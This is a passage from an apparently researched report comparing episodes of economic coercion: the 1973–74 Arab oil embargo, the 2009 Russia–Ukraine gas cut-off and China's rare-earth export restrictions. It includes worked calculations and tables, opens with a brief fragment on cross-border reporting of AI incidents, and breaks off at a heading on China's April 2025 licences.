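Australia is not a party to the arrangement. Friendly governments have less reason to fear that an accident will lead to war, but they still need someone to call. Australia could ask Washington for a similar contact point, or the EU could raise one in its existing technology dialogue. But the US government can only pass on what it knows. Without an American law requiring developers to report incidents abroad promptly, Washington might have had nothing to pass on during the month OpenAI spent checking its facts.

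## The Arab oil embargo of 1973–1974

The AI disputes of 2025 and 2026 are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects, but historians have had half a century to study the oil crisis of 1973–1974. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land it had occupied since the Six-Day War of 1967. The Soviet Union flew supplies to the Arab armies, and the United States did the same for Israel. Arab exporters then used their oil to pressure Israel's supporters.

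### Three separate actions

The crisis involved a price rise, a general cut in production and an embargo on named countries. Different groups of states took these actions for different reasons, though accounts often merge them.

On 16 October six Persian Gulf countries raised the posted price of crude oil by 70%, to $5.11 a barrel, as Time's *OIL* reported. The posted price was a theoretical figure that governments used to calculate oil companies' royalties and taxes. In late December the Gulf producers raised it again, to about $11.60, and other members of OPEC, the wider organisation of oil exporters, followed within days. The price rise carried no political conditions, and one of the six countries, Iran, is not Arab and did not join the action against Israel's supporters.

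On 17 October 1973 OAPEC, an organisation of Arab oil exporters, announced that its members would cut output by at least 5% immediately and by another 5% each month. The cuts would continue until Israel withdrew from occupied Arab land and Palestinian refugees regained their rights, according to the White House Situation Room's *Evening Notes* (1973). In early November the producers reduced output to about 25% below September's level. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004) explains that this figure included the oil they withheld from embargoed countries.

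The embargo on the United States followed President Nixon's request to Congress on 19 October for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel. Libya stopped its exports to the United States that day and the other Arab exporters followed the next day, according to the Center for Israel Education. The embargo also covered the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia, and later Denmark. The Dutch government had openly backed Israel and secretly sent it ammunition and spare parts. Much of north-western Europe received its oil through the Dutch port of Rotterdam.

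| | Price rise | Production cuts | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Gulf producers, then the rest of OPEC | Most Arab exporters | Arab exporters |
| Start | 16 October 1973 | 17 October 1973 | 19–20 October 1973 for the United States |
| Who faced it | All importers | All importers, with exemptions for "friendly" states | The United States, the Netherlands and a few others |
| End | Prices stayed high | Eased from late December | March 1974 for the United States, 10 July for the Netherlands |

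In *The Prize* (1991), a history of the oil industry, Daniel Yergin estimates that Arab output fell from 20.8 million barrels a day in early October to 15.8 million in December. Other producers added 0.6 million, so the net loss was 4.4 million barrels a day, about 9% of the non-communist world's supply.

### Why the embargo did not isolate its targets

Crude oil varies in quality, but many refineries can process Nigerian or Iranian oil in place of Saudi oil. The Arab governments controlled the wells, but a few large Western companies still controlled most of the tankers and decided where each cargo went. These companies sent non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil to other countries.

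Suppose the world uses 100 barrels a day, of which Arab producers supply 40. An embargoed country uses 30 barrels and all other importers use 70, and both get 40 percent of their oil from Arab producers. The Arab producers then cut output by a quarter and sell nothing to the embargoed country.

| | Before | After the companies redirect their tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed country | 12 Arab + 18 other = 30 | 0 Arab + 27 other = 27 |
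| Other importers | 28 Arab + 42 other = 70 | 30 Arab + 33 other = 63 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

With the tankers rerouted, every country loses 10% of its oil. If the tankers had kept to their old routes, the embargoed country would have lost 12 of its 30 barrels, or 40%, while the others could have gone on as before. An embargo without a production cut would have caused no shortage once the tankers were rerouted. Rerouting fails only if the embargoed countries need more oil than all the non-Arab producers can supply.

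Shell's board called its version of this rule "equal misery". The company tripled its deliveries from Nigeria to the Netherlands and doubled those from Iran, according to Anthony Sampson, a historian of the oil industry. He quotes the Harvard professor Robert Stobaugh, who concluded that the companies "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent".

Governments did less than the oil companies to help the Netherlands. Britain, which the Arab producers had classed as friendly, refused to share oil with the Dutch and opposed the companies' efforts to spread the shortage. But the Dutch could threaten to stop exporting natural gas, which their neighbours relied on. Licklider (1988) reports in *The Power of Oil* that such a threat was part of the reason the other European governments finally responded.

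The Dutch government banned Sunday driving and, in January 1974, rationed petrol. It expected that month's oil supply to be 70% of the previous year's, but the actual figure was over 80%. Because people were using less, stocks at the end of January were 20% higher than a year earlier. Hellema and colleagues, who worked from Dutch government archives, judge the rationing unnecessary. They accept another historian's conclusion that the embargo on the Netherlands harmed some "friendly" European states more than it harmed the Dutch.

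Arab governments knew about the rerouting. Time's *EUROPE* suggested that they tolerated it because stopping Rotterdam's trade could have caused an economic collapse they didn't want, while the threat to stop it worried all of Europe. They may also have had no practical way to check where each barrel went.

The United States was even harder to isolate, since it produced most of its own oil. American drivers nevertheless queued for hours that winter, partly because federal controls held down the price of petrol and officials decided which regions received it.

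### Why the price rise reached everyone

Importers could replace missing oil by redirecting tankers, but they still paid the new, higher price. Non-Arab exporters had no reason to sell for less than the Gulf producers, and frightened buyers were bidding against each other. France, Britain and Japan sought their own deals with producers, sometimes accepting very high prices or offering weapons and technology.

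Scholastic Upfront gives the cost of a barrel as $2.90 before the embargo and $11.65 in January 1974. At those prices, the yearly bill for a country importing a million barrels a day would change as follows:

1,000,000 × 365 × $2.90 ≈ $1.06 billion

1,000,000 × 365 × $11.65 ≈ $4.25 billion

The country pays about $3.2 billion more whether or not it is embargoed. These were official prices, and what companies paid differed somewhat. A producer that cut its sales by a quarter would still take in about three times as much as before, because selling 75% as much oil at $11.65 a barrel brings in $8.74 for each barrel it used to sell. Producers could therefore afford the production cuts, which had also helped them raise the price by making oil scarce.

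The rise in oil prices did the most lasting damage to poor countries that imported oil and had little to sell in return. The Netherlands was luckier, because it could link the price of its gas exports to that of oil.

### What the producers asked for and what they got

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, responded first. On 6 November its nine governments declared that Israel needed to end "the territorial occupation which it has maintained since the conflict of 1967" and that a peace settlement must take account of the Palestinians' legitimate rights (United Nations, *Letter dated 6 November 1973 from the Permanent Representative of Denmark*, 1973).

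The wording let the nine governments sign the new text without settling an old argument over UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967. The resolution's English version required Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, which could mean only some of them, while the French version implied all of them. Several governments, including the Dutch, reportedly gave the new text their own private interpretations. On 18 November the Arab producers exempted the Community's members, except the Netherlands and Denmark, from December's further 5% cut.

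Japan went further. It imported more than 80% of its oil from the Middle East, and on 24 October officials in its foreign ministry were already urging a position close to those of Britain and France (Japanese Foreign Ministry, *Our position regarding the Middle East conflict*, 1973). On 6 November it issued a statement much like the European one but got no exemption from the oil cuts. On 19 November an Arab oil minister announced that Japan would have to break off relations with Israel to escape the cuts, according to Reuters' *AUSTRIA* (1973).

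Three days later, the Japanese government demanded that Israel withdraw from all the territories it had occupied in 1967, and added that it might have to reconsider its policy towards Israel. The US government publicly regretted the statement. Japan also promised Arab countries large sums in aid, but seems not to have delivered much of it. On 25 December OAPEC (1973) exempted Japan from the general cut, although Japan had not broken off relations with Israel. OAPEC cited Japan's change of policy and its economic difficulties.

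The Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, refused to go beyond the November declaration even when his own diplomats urged him to, because he expected any new statement to invite further demands. The embargo on his country lasted until July, though by spring it was doing little harm. The Dutch had refused to let planned talks between Europe and the Arab states progress while the embargo lasted. Saudi Arabia apparently kept it in place to obstruct those talks, in which its rivals Egypt and Algeria stood to gain influence.

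The producers' main demand was an Israeli withdrawal, and only the United States could put serious pressure on Israel. In January 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, negotiated an agreement under which Israel pulled back from part of Sinai. According to the US State Department, the prospect of a similar agreement between Israel and Syria was enough for most Arab producers to lift the embargo on the United States in March. Israel signed that agreement in May and gave up a small part of the land it held on the Golan Heights. It kept the rest, along with the West Bank, Gaza and East Jerusalem. The producers had ended their embargo without getting the withdrawal they demanded in October.

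### Did the oil weapon work?

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the embargo worked, partly because they use different tests. Licklider used public records and interviews to study the policies of the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States from 1967 to 1982. He concluded that the embargo and the production cuts did not significantly change those policies. The Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same position in 1972, before the crisis, and Britain was already leaning towards the Arab side. Canada depended less on Middle Eastern oil than the other four but changed its position quickly, abstaining on a UN resolution about the Palestinians that it had opposed the year before.

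Others saw a major success. Klaus Knorr, a scholar of economic power, listed the episode as one of only four successful cases of economic coercion, although he doubted that the embargo itself had contributed much. Friedman, Seabury and Wildavsky wrote in 1975 that the embargo may have been the most decisive part of the war, because it led to a diplomatic outcome unfavourable to Israel.

Japan offers the best evidence of influence. Its government repeated its old position, issued a moderate statement, saw the Europeans get an exemption that Japan did not, and then made a stronger statement within days. That sequence is difficult to explain without oil. But Japan had voted for a UN resolution on Palestinian rights as early as 1970, and *Japanese Foreign Policy toward the Middle East 1973 to 1990* argues that the stronger November statement never led to practical action. Japan also made that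 statement when nobody knew how severe the shortage would become.

The embargo's effect on American policy is harder to judge. Before the war, Washington had put little pressure on Israel to make concessions, and afterwards Kissinger spent months extracting them. The embargo gave him a reason to hurry, but so did the war, in which the Soviet Union had threatened to intervene and the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert. Licklider also notes that the Americans were already working on a ceasefire when the embargo began. The embargo probably made a settlement more urgent for Washington, but the record cannot show that it caused the change in policy.

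### Emergency stocks and sharing

In 1973 the Dutch depended on oil companies to spread the shortage fairly. Their prime minister, Joop den Uyl, said in January 1974, "It is unacceptable that private enterprise should determine where the oil goes." The next month Kissinger brought the main importing countries together in Washington to prepare a joint response. France objected to a consumers' front against the producers and stayed out of the plan that followed.

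On 18 November 1974, the United States and 15 other countries signed an agreement on an International Energy Program, to be run by a new International Energy Agency (IEA), according to GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program*. Members had to hold emergency stocks equal to 60 days of net imports, later raised to 90. If the group lost 7% of its normal supply, each member had to cut consumption by 7%, and a formula would determine how they shared the remaining oil. At a loss of 12%, the required cut rose to 10%. A single member that lost more than 7% could also ask for help. Governments gave themselves the legal powers to carry this out. In the United States, *42 USC 6271* allows the president to order oil companies to deliver the shares.

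A stock lasts much longer in a partial cut-off than its name suggests, because it only has to replace the missing oil. If a country normally imports M barrels a day, it holds 90M barrels. A 20% cut leaves it short of 0.2M barrels a day, so the stock lasts:

90M / 0.2M = 450 days

| Cut in imports | Days that a 90-day stock lasts |
|---|---|
| 7% | 1,286 |
| 20% | 450 |
| 50% | 180 |
| 100% | 90 |

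If an exporter withheld a fifth of the country's imports, the stock would last about 450 days. If the country imported all its oil and cut consumption by 7%, the daily shortfall would drop to 13% of normal imports and the stock would last about 692 days. But some oil at the bottom of tanks or in pipelines is always out of reach. If a tenth of the stock were unusable, the 450 days would fall to 405.

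Stocks are less effective against a price rise. After the 1979 Iranian revolution, the price of oil more than doubled, although the group as a whole did not lose enough oil to trigger general sharing. Governments can restrain prices by selling from their stocks early, but the 1974 rules were designed for a physical shortage.

### New fields, other fuels and efficiency

Oil stocks reduce a country's sensitivity to a cut-off, while lasting alternatives reduce its vulnerability. High oil prices paid for many of those alternatives. Oil companies could now profit from expensive fields in the North Sea, where British production began in 1975. Companies had discovered Alaska's largest field in 1968, and Congress cleared the way for a pipeline there in November 1973. Oil began to flow through it in 1977.

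Power stations could change fuel more easily than cars could. France started a large nuclear programme in 1974, and by 1990 reactors generated about three-quarters of its electricity. American utilities turned to coal and nuclear power, and oil's share of US electricity fell from about 17% in 1973 to 4% in 1985. For cars, a 1975 law required American manufacturers to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the 1974 level.

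On 7 November 1973, Nixon launched Project Independence to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980 (U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*), but American oil imports were higher in 1977 than in 1973.

The exporters felt the full effect in the 1980s, after the second price rise had given importers another reason to adjust. OPEC's output fell by roughly half between 1979 and 1985. Saudi Arabia made the deepest cuts to hold up the price, but it eventually gave up, and the price collapsed in 1986. The producers had earned enormous sums in the meantime, so the price rise was hardly a mistake, but they could not keep both the high price and their market share.

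### The bauxite cartel

OPEC's success encouraged exporters of other raw materials. In March 1974 seven countries, including Jamaica, Guinea and Australia, founded the International Bauxite Association. Nearly all aluminium comes from bauxite, and the members mined most of the non-communist world's supply.

Within months, Michael Manley's government in Jamaica imposed a levy on the aluminium companies, set at 7.5% of the price of the aluminium that their bauxite would yield. Jamaica's bauxite revenue rose several times over. The ore made up a small part of the cost of aluminium, so the companies could afford the levy. Several other Caribbean producers introduced similar levies.

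Australia, the largest bauxite producer, was a rich country with room to expand its mines, and it preferred to sell more ore rather than defend a high price. Guinea also wanted to produce more, and Brazil, which never joined the producers' association, was opening new mines. The companies shifted production towards these countries, and Jamaica's output fell from about 15 million tonnes in 1974 to about 10 million in 1976.

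Substitutes limited how much the members could charge for bauxite, even when they agreed. Manufacturers could recycle scrap aluminium or, in many products, use steel, copper or plastic instead. Companies also knew how to extract aluminium from ordinary clay, which cost more than using bauxite but would have become worthwhile if bauxite prices had risen far enough. The association never gained control over its members' output, and it dissolved in 1994.

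## The Russia–Ukraine gas cut-off of January 2009

Most of Europe's imported natural gas arrives through fixed pipelines, which cannot be redirected the way oil companies could redirect tankers in 1973. On 1 January 2009 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, stopped supplying Ukraine. On 7 January the flow of Russian gas through Ukraine to other countries also stopped, and it did not resume until 20 January. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

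### Supplier, transit state and buyers

Soviet planners built the gas pipelines on the assumption that Russia and Ukraine would keep working together. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine still needed Russian gas, and Russia still needed the pipelines that crossed Ukraine. By the late 2000s, Ukraine was importing about 50 billion cubic metres a year and carrying about 80% of Russia's gas exports to Europe, according to *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009* (Pirani, Stern and Yafimava, Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, 2009).

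European buyers depended on both countries. The European Commission's *The January 2009 Gas Supply Disruption to the EU* (2009) reports that the EU imported 58% of its gas, that 42% of those imports came from Russia, and that about 80% of the Russian gas crossed Ukraine:

0.58 × 0.42 × 0.80 ≈ 0.19

About a fifth of the EU's gas therefore came through Ukraine.

Ukraine's bargaining power came from receiving its gas through the same system as Europe's. Gazprom's order for 20 January 2009 was 348.8 million cubic metres for transit and 75 million for Ukraine. If Gazprom withheld the 75 million and Ukraine took the same amount from the transit gas, Ukraine would lose nothing, while customers further west would receive 22% less than they ordered. At $450 per thousand cubic metres, roughly the European price at the time, Gazprom would lose about $34 million in sales a day. It could be sure of cutting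 off Ukraine only by stopping transit as well, which Pirani and colleagues estimate would cost it around $100 million a day.

Ukraine's power as a transit country was limited because it earned about $2.2 billion a year from transit, and every interruption gave Russia and its customers another reason to build pipelines that bypassed it.

Ukraine had already used this tactic in January 2006, when Russia cut off its supply for three days in a dispute over prices. Ukraine took gas meant for Europe, and deliveries to some central European countries fell briefly. Ukrainian officials denied taking the gas, but Pirani and colleagues see no other explanation for the shortfall unless Gazprom failed to deliver. The settlement set Ukraine's price at $95 per thousand cubic metres, less than half of what Gazprom wanted. It also made RosUkrEnergo, a trading company owned by Gazprom and two Ukrainian businessmen,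 the sole supplier of Ukraine's imports.

### Prices, debts and transit fees

Gazprom wanted Ukraine to pay the "netback" price, which is the price at the European border minus the cost of moving the gas there. For 2008, Pirani and colleagues estimate this at:

$368 − $41 = $327 per thousand cubic metres

Ukraine paid $179.50 per thousand cubic metres. On 50 billion cubic metres a year, its discount from the European price was worth about $7.4 billion, although the European price is an estimate because the contracts were secret.

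In October 2008 Prime Ministers Vladimir Putin of Russia and Yulia Tymoshenko of Ukraine agreed to move to market prices within three years and to remove RosUkrEnergo from the trade. The agreement required Ukraine first to clear its debts, which Gazprom put at about $2.2 billion in mid-December. Naftogaz, Ukraine's state gas company, made a final payment of $1.52 billion on 30 December, but Gazprom demanded another $614 million in fines and penalties. The supply arrangements expired on 31 December.

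By then the two sides' offers were fairly close. The transit fee below is the charge for moving a thousand cubic metres 100 kilometres.

| | Gazprom's last offer for 2009 | Ukraine's proposal of 1 January | Approximate yearly value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas price per thousand cubic metres | $250 | $201 | $2.0 billion |
| Transit fee | $1.70 | $2.00 | $0.4 billion |

These values assume that Ukraine buys 40 billion cubic metres, the amount it later contracted for in 2009, and that transit stays near its 2008 level. Gazprom lost between $1.5 billion and $2 billion in sales during the two-week halt, which was most of the revenue in dispute for the whole year, although it still had the gas to sell later.

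Ukraine had reasons to wait. It had 16 billion cubic metres of gas in storage, and prices were about to fall because European contracts tied them to the price of oil. Its leaders were also divided. Gazprom claimed that Tymoshenko had accepted its terms on 31 December but that President Viktor Yushchenko had stopped her from flying to Moscow to sign, which Yushchenko denied.

### From the first cut to the restart

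| Date in January 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gazprom stops supplying Ukraine but keeps sending gas for Europe |
| 2 | Deliveries fall in Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria |
| 3 | Naftogaz says it will take gas from the transit flow to run its pipelines |
| 5 | On television, Putin approves Gazprom's proposal to send less gas |
| 6 | The Balkan route stops at about 1 a.m.; by 10 a.m. Slovakia receives about 10% of its usual flow |
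| 7 | All transit stops |
| 11–12 | International monitors take up their positions |
| 13–17 | Gazprom says it tries daily to restart transit and that Ukraine refuses the gas |
| 18–19 | Putin and Tymoshenko reach an agreement, and the companies sign contracts |
| 20 | Gas flows again, and deliveries are returning to normal two days later |

The EU lost about 300 million cubic metres of gas a day, or roughly 3.9 billion over 13 days. Gazprom replaced about 12% of this by sending more through Belarus and Turkey.

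Bulgaria lost all its Russian gas and could not import any from elsewhere. Neighbouring Turkey had gas, but the pipeline between the two countries could only carry it towards Turkey. Bulgaria's storage could meet about a third of demand, and only for two or three days. Factories had to cut their consumption, and many poorer households turned to electric heaters or wood.

Slovakia lost 97% of its supply but had enough gas in storage to cover about three-quarters of demand for several weeks. The shortage still severely strained its electricity system, and the government considered reopening a nuclear reactor at Bohunice. On 18 January pipeline operators reversed the main line to bring gas from the Czech Republic. Greece did the same for Bulgaria a day later, just before Russian supplies returned.

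The EU as a whole had enough gas but lacked the connections to bring it to the worst-hit countries. The European Commission estimated that spare storage could have released around 800 million cubic metres a day, more than twice the loss.

### Theft or fuel?

Gazprom accused Ukraine of stealing 65.3 million cubic metres in the first four days. Naftogaz replied that it needed up to 23 million a day to power the compressors that push gas through the pipelines, and that without a new contract it could take this "technical gas" from the transit flow. Transit companies normally provide such fuel themselves and include the cost in their fee. On 7 January Naftogaz published its own figures, in millions of cubic metres:

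| January | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered from Russia | 318 | 300 | 293 | 303 | 214 | 60 |
| Left for Europe and Moldova | 318 | 295 | 270 | 269 | 228 | 55 |
| Difference | 0 | 5 | 23 | 34 | −14 | 4 |

For the first four days the differences add up to 62 million, within about 5% of Gazprom's figure. The companies therefore nearly agreed on how much gas was missing and disagreed mainly over whether Ukraine was entitled to it. Naftogaz's total for all six days was only 52 million because more gas left Ukraine on 5 January than entered it. This can happen because pipelines hold a large amount of gas under pressure.

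Gazprom and Naftogaz disagreed about the facts of the shutdown. Gazprom said that Ukraine had closed three of the four transit pipelines at 2:30 a.m. on 6 January, which Naftogaz denied. The next day Gazprom said it had stopped sending gas because Ukraine had shut the system, while Naftogaz said it had shut the system because the gas stopped at 7:44 a.m. But Gazprom acknowledged sending only about 65 million cubic metres on 6 January, half of what it said its customers had ordered. It expected Ukraine to supply the rest to make up for the gas Ukraine had taken.

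Outsiders could not check these claims. The EU could measure gas arriving at its own border, but no independent party measured what Russia sent into Ukraine, as DW reported. If 200 million cubic metres reached the EU instead of 300 million, Ukraine might have taken the missing 100 million, or Gazprom might have sent only 200 million.

### What the monitors could establish

Monitors with readings from both ends of the Ukrainian system could subtract one from the other. Gazprom's *Terms of reference for the monitoring of the transit of natural gas* lists five metering stations in Russia, five in Ukraine, and Ukraine's underground storage. The monitors would send their data to Brussels, Moscow and Kyiv in real time. The European Commission, both governments, Gazprom, Naftogaz and the European companies that bought the gas all supplied monitors, so neither side had to trust the other's readings.

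Deploying the monitors took longer than it should have. Tymoshenko added a note to her signature referring to a declaration that blamed Russia for the crisis. Russia objected, and everyone had to sign again without the note. By the time the monitors were in place, the disputed events of 1–7 January were over.

On 13 January, monitors in Russia reported that little or no gas was flowing, and a Commission spokeswoman declined to say why (RFE/RL, 2009). The Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, said neither country had yet given the monitors full access (VOA, 2009).

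Gazprom's *Reports by international monitors confirm Ukraine has blocked transit of Russian gas* cites hourly records, signed by the monitors, that showed gas at high pressure at Sudzha, on the Russian side of the border, and none moving west out of Ukraine. The records supported Gazprom's claim that Ukraine was refusing gas, and Ukraine admitted blocking it. RTÉ reported that Ukraine blamed what it called Gazprom's "unacceptable" conditions.

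Ukraine also had a technical argument. Gazprom's *Ukraine still refuses to transit Russian gas to Europe* describes a request to send 99.2 million cubic metres a day through Sudzha alone, less than a third of what Gazprom ordered for transit on 20 January. Naftogaz had reversed its pipelines to carry gas from storage in the west to cities in the south and east. It said it could not accept Russian gas on that route without cutting off several Ukrainian regions. Pirani and colleagues accept that this was a real obstacle, but doubt that engineers could have improvised such a large reversal and suspect that Naftogaz had prepared for a shutdown.

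The monitors' readings could not show whether Ukraine was obliged to carry the gas. Gazprom argued that a 2002 transit contract, due to run until the end of 2013, still applied. A court in Kyiv declared the contract void on 9 January because the two governments had not signed the yearly protocols it required. Ukraine had also ratified the Energy Charter Treaty, which requires transit to continue during a dispute.

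Pirani and colleagues judge that Gazprom had much the stronger legal case, although they had not seen all the contracts or flow records. They also call Putin's decision to reduce deliveries on 5 January commercially irrational, and suggest he may have wanted to punish Ukraine or to draw Europe into the argument over who should control Ukraine's pipelines. They criticise Ukraine for joining the monitoring agreement in bad faith, when it already intended to refuse transit until it had new contracts.

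The European Commission never publicly assigned blame. In its later assessment, it called its own work as information gatherer, mediator and monitor "fundamental" to a solution. Pirani and colleagues at Oxford thought the Commission's role was minor and gave more credit to European gas companies, which provided most of the monitors and offered to pay for the gas needed to restart the pipelines. The researchers relied partly on private contact with those companies.

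Deploying the monitors earlier would have helped more. Russia had formally warned the EU on 18 December, which left two weeks to negotiate access. Monitors in place on 1 January could have recorded who reduced the flow first. They probably would not have deterred Naftogaz from taking technical gas, since it did so openly.

### The contracts and the later arbitration

The contracts of 19 January covered ten years. Ukraine would pay 80% of a European price in 2009 and the full price from 2010. For the first quarter of 2009 this came to:

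0.80 × $450 = $360 per thousand cubic metres

Ukraine thus started out paying much more than the $250 it could have had in December, though the price fell later in the year along with the price of oil. From 2010 it also had to pay for at least 41.6 billion cubic metres a year (80% of 52 billion), whether or not it took the gas. The transit fee stayed at $1.70 for 2009 and would then rise. Gazprom promised to send at least 110 billion cubic metres a year through Ukraine, and RosUkrEnergo lost its place in the trade.

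The settlement also gave Naftogaz gas that RosUkrEnergo had been storing in Ukraine. RosUkrEnergo went to arbitration in Stockholm, and in 2010 the tribunal ordered Naftogaz to return about 12 billion cubic metres, including a penalty. In April 2010 Ukraine had obtained a gas discount of up to $100 per thousand cubic metres from Russia in return for extending the Russian navy's lease in Crimea to 2042.

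Gazprom and Naftogaz began a larger arbitration in 2014. Gazprom claimed tens of billions of dollars for gas that Ukraine had not bought. In December 2017 the tribunal rejected most of that claim and cut Ukraine's minimum purchase to about 4 billion cubic metres a year, but ordered Naftogaz to pay about $2 billion for gas it had received. Two months later the tribunal ordered Gazprom to pay $4.6 billion for sending less gas through Ukraine than it had promised. Gazprom paid the difference between the two awards with interest, $2.9 billion in total, in December 2019 as part of a new transit deal. The awards concerned the companies' conduct under the 2009 contracts and did not decide who had stopped the gas in January 2009.

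### Pipelines around Ukraine and gas from the west

Russia improved its outside option by building pipelines around Ukraine. Nord Stream, under the Baltic Sea, opened in 2011 and could soon carry 55 billion cubic metres a year to Germany, nearly half of what Ukraine had carried to Europe in 2008. TurkStream, under the Black Sea, followed in 2020, replacing South Stream, an earlier project that Russia had abandoned. Pirani and colleagues had argued that most European countries would barely have noticed the January 2009 dispute if Nord Stream and South Stream had existed then. Such pipelines reduced Ukraine's power over Russia but left the buyers just as dependent on Gazprom.

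The buyers' best protection was the ability to get gas from one another. An EU regulation of 2010 required most cross-border pipelines to be able to carry gas in both directions, and required countries to show that they could meet demand on a very cold day if their largest piece of gas infrastructure failed. The Commission noted that companies had little commercial reason to pay for capacity needed only in a rare crisis, so governments had to push for it. More storage also helped, but a country with little storage still needed a pipeline to get gas from its neighbours.

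Ukraine benefited as well. Slovakia began sending it large volumes of gas in 2014, and in November 2015 Ukraine stopped buying directly from Gazprom. Much of the gas it bought from Europe was originally Russian, but European companies owned it and could sell it to Ukraine without Gazprom's consent.

Bulgaria took longer to find alternatives. It still bought most of its gas from Russia when Gazprom cut it off in April 2022 for refusing to pay in roubles. It managed with liquefied gas and supplies through Greece. A new pipeline from Greece opened that October, more than thirteen years after the 2009 crisis.

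Ukraine, by then at war with Russia, refused to renew the last transit contract, which expired on 1 January 2025. Slovakia lost its direct route and began importing Russian gas through TurkStream a month later. The Ukrainian route carried about 15 billion cubic metres in 2024, compared with 117 billion in 2008, so its closure caused far less disruption than the halt of January 2009.

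## China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010 and 2025

Buyers of rare earths depend on China because it has most of the plants that separate the metals and make magnets from them. They don't rely on fixed pipelines as buyers of Russian gas did, since a single large cargo ship could carry all the rare earths Japan imports in a year. In September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japanese companies found that China had stopped shipping rare earths to them. In 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China introduced two sets of export controls and later suspended the second.

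### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. They are not especially rare, and cerium is about as common in the Earth's crust as copper. Their most important use is in strong permanent magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. These magnets are mainly iron, neodymium and boron, with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot.

The metals occur mixed together, and separating them is hard. Refiners dissolve the concentrated ore in acid and mix it with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. They let the two liquids settle and repeat the process. Suppose each step improves the ratio of one metal to the other by a factor of 1.5. Starting from equal amounts, 17 steps give:

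1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985

That is 985 parts to 1, or 99.9% purity. A real plant needs hundreds of steps, because it has to recover both metals and repeat the work for each neighbouring pair. Other factories then turn the separated oxides into metal, alloy it, grind it to powder, and press and bake the powder into magnets. Separation also leaves acidic and sometimes radioactive waste, so new plants have trouble getting permits.

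China's share of world rare-earth production rises from mining to refining to magnet-making. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that China does 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining. *Milliardendeals, neue Pentagon-Regeln* (2026), a paid advertisement for mining shares, cites the same agency as saying that China made 94% of sintered (baked) magnets in 2024. A company that opens a mine elsewhere may still have to send its ore to China for refining.

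### Was there an embargo in 2010?

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. About two days later, Japanese importers found that Chinese ports were no longer loading rare earths for Japan. The New York Times reported an embargo, which the Chinese government denied. Japanese prosecutors released the captain on 24 September, but shipments did not return to normal until late November.

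The timing and the importers' accounts suggest a deliberate embargo. All 31 companies in a survey by Japan's trade ministry reported problems. But China had announced in July, before the collision, that it would cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72% from a year earlier, so some exporters may have run out of quota. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later compared imports at different Japanese ports and found no uniform fall after the reported halt. Shipments to Europe and the United States also reportedly slowed in October, which would be unexpected if the measure was aimed at Japan.

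The evidence probably best fits an informal slowdown by customs officials, with or without an order from Beijing. The slowdown probably did not free the captain. Few Japanese companies could have run out of rare earths in three days, and China had also broken off ministerial contacts and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company. Officials then held up shipments for two more months, which they had no reason to do if his release was the only aim.

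### Prices, Lynas and the WTO ruling

The smaller quotas and the fear of another halt drove prices up. Outside China, the price of cerium oxide, a glass-polishing powder, rose from about $5 a kilogram in early 2010 to more than $100 in mid-2011, then fell below $10 by late 2013. Neodymium oxide rose from about $20 in 2009 to more than $300, then fell to around $70. Glassmakers had learned to recycle their polishing powder, magnet makers used less dysprosium, and smugglers brought large amounts of rare earths out of China.

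Japan's government set aside ¥100 billion, about $1.2 billion at the time, for recycling, substitutes, stockpiles and foreign mines. In March 2011 its resources agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into the Australian company Lynas, which was developing a mine in Western Australia and a separation plant in Malaysia. Lynas promised Japanese customers at least 8,500 tonnes a year for ten years. It nearly failed when prices fell, and survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased their terms. Over the following decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports dropped from roughly 90% to about 60%.

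The United States, the EU and Japan also challenged China's export quotas and duties at the World Trade Organization. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource and reducing pollution. In March 2014 a WTO panel rejected this defence and found that the quotas served industrial policy, and the appeal judges agreed in August. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015 and the duties that May. Falling demand had already removed much of the pressure before the ruling, and exporters had failed to fill their quotas in 2011 and 2012. The case did not settle whether China had embargoed Japan.

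### Fifteen years of diversification

Low prices after 2012 helped buyers but badly hurt China's competitors. The American company Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. Its successor, MP Materials, sent most of its concentrated ore to China for processing until 2025. Lynas separated rare earths outside China but produced no separated dysprosium or terbium until 2025. Chinese refiners therefore kept almost complete control of these two metals, which magnets need to work at high temperatures. In 2023 China also banned exports of its separation technology.

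Manufacturers had little financial reason to pay for a second supplier. Suppose a company makes 100,000 electric cars a year, each with $120 worth of magnets, and magnets from outside China cost 50% more. Switching would cost $60 a car, or $6 million a year. If a shortage closed the factory for two weeks, the company would lose production of about 3,850 cars. At a profit of $2,000 each, it would lose $7.7 million, some of which it could recover by working overtime later. Switching would be worth the money only if the chance of such a closure was nearly 80% each year. A government would also count the lost wages and the harm to suppliers and the armed forces, but Japan was unusual in paying to keep a non-Chinese producer in business.

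### The April 2025 licences

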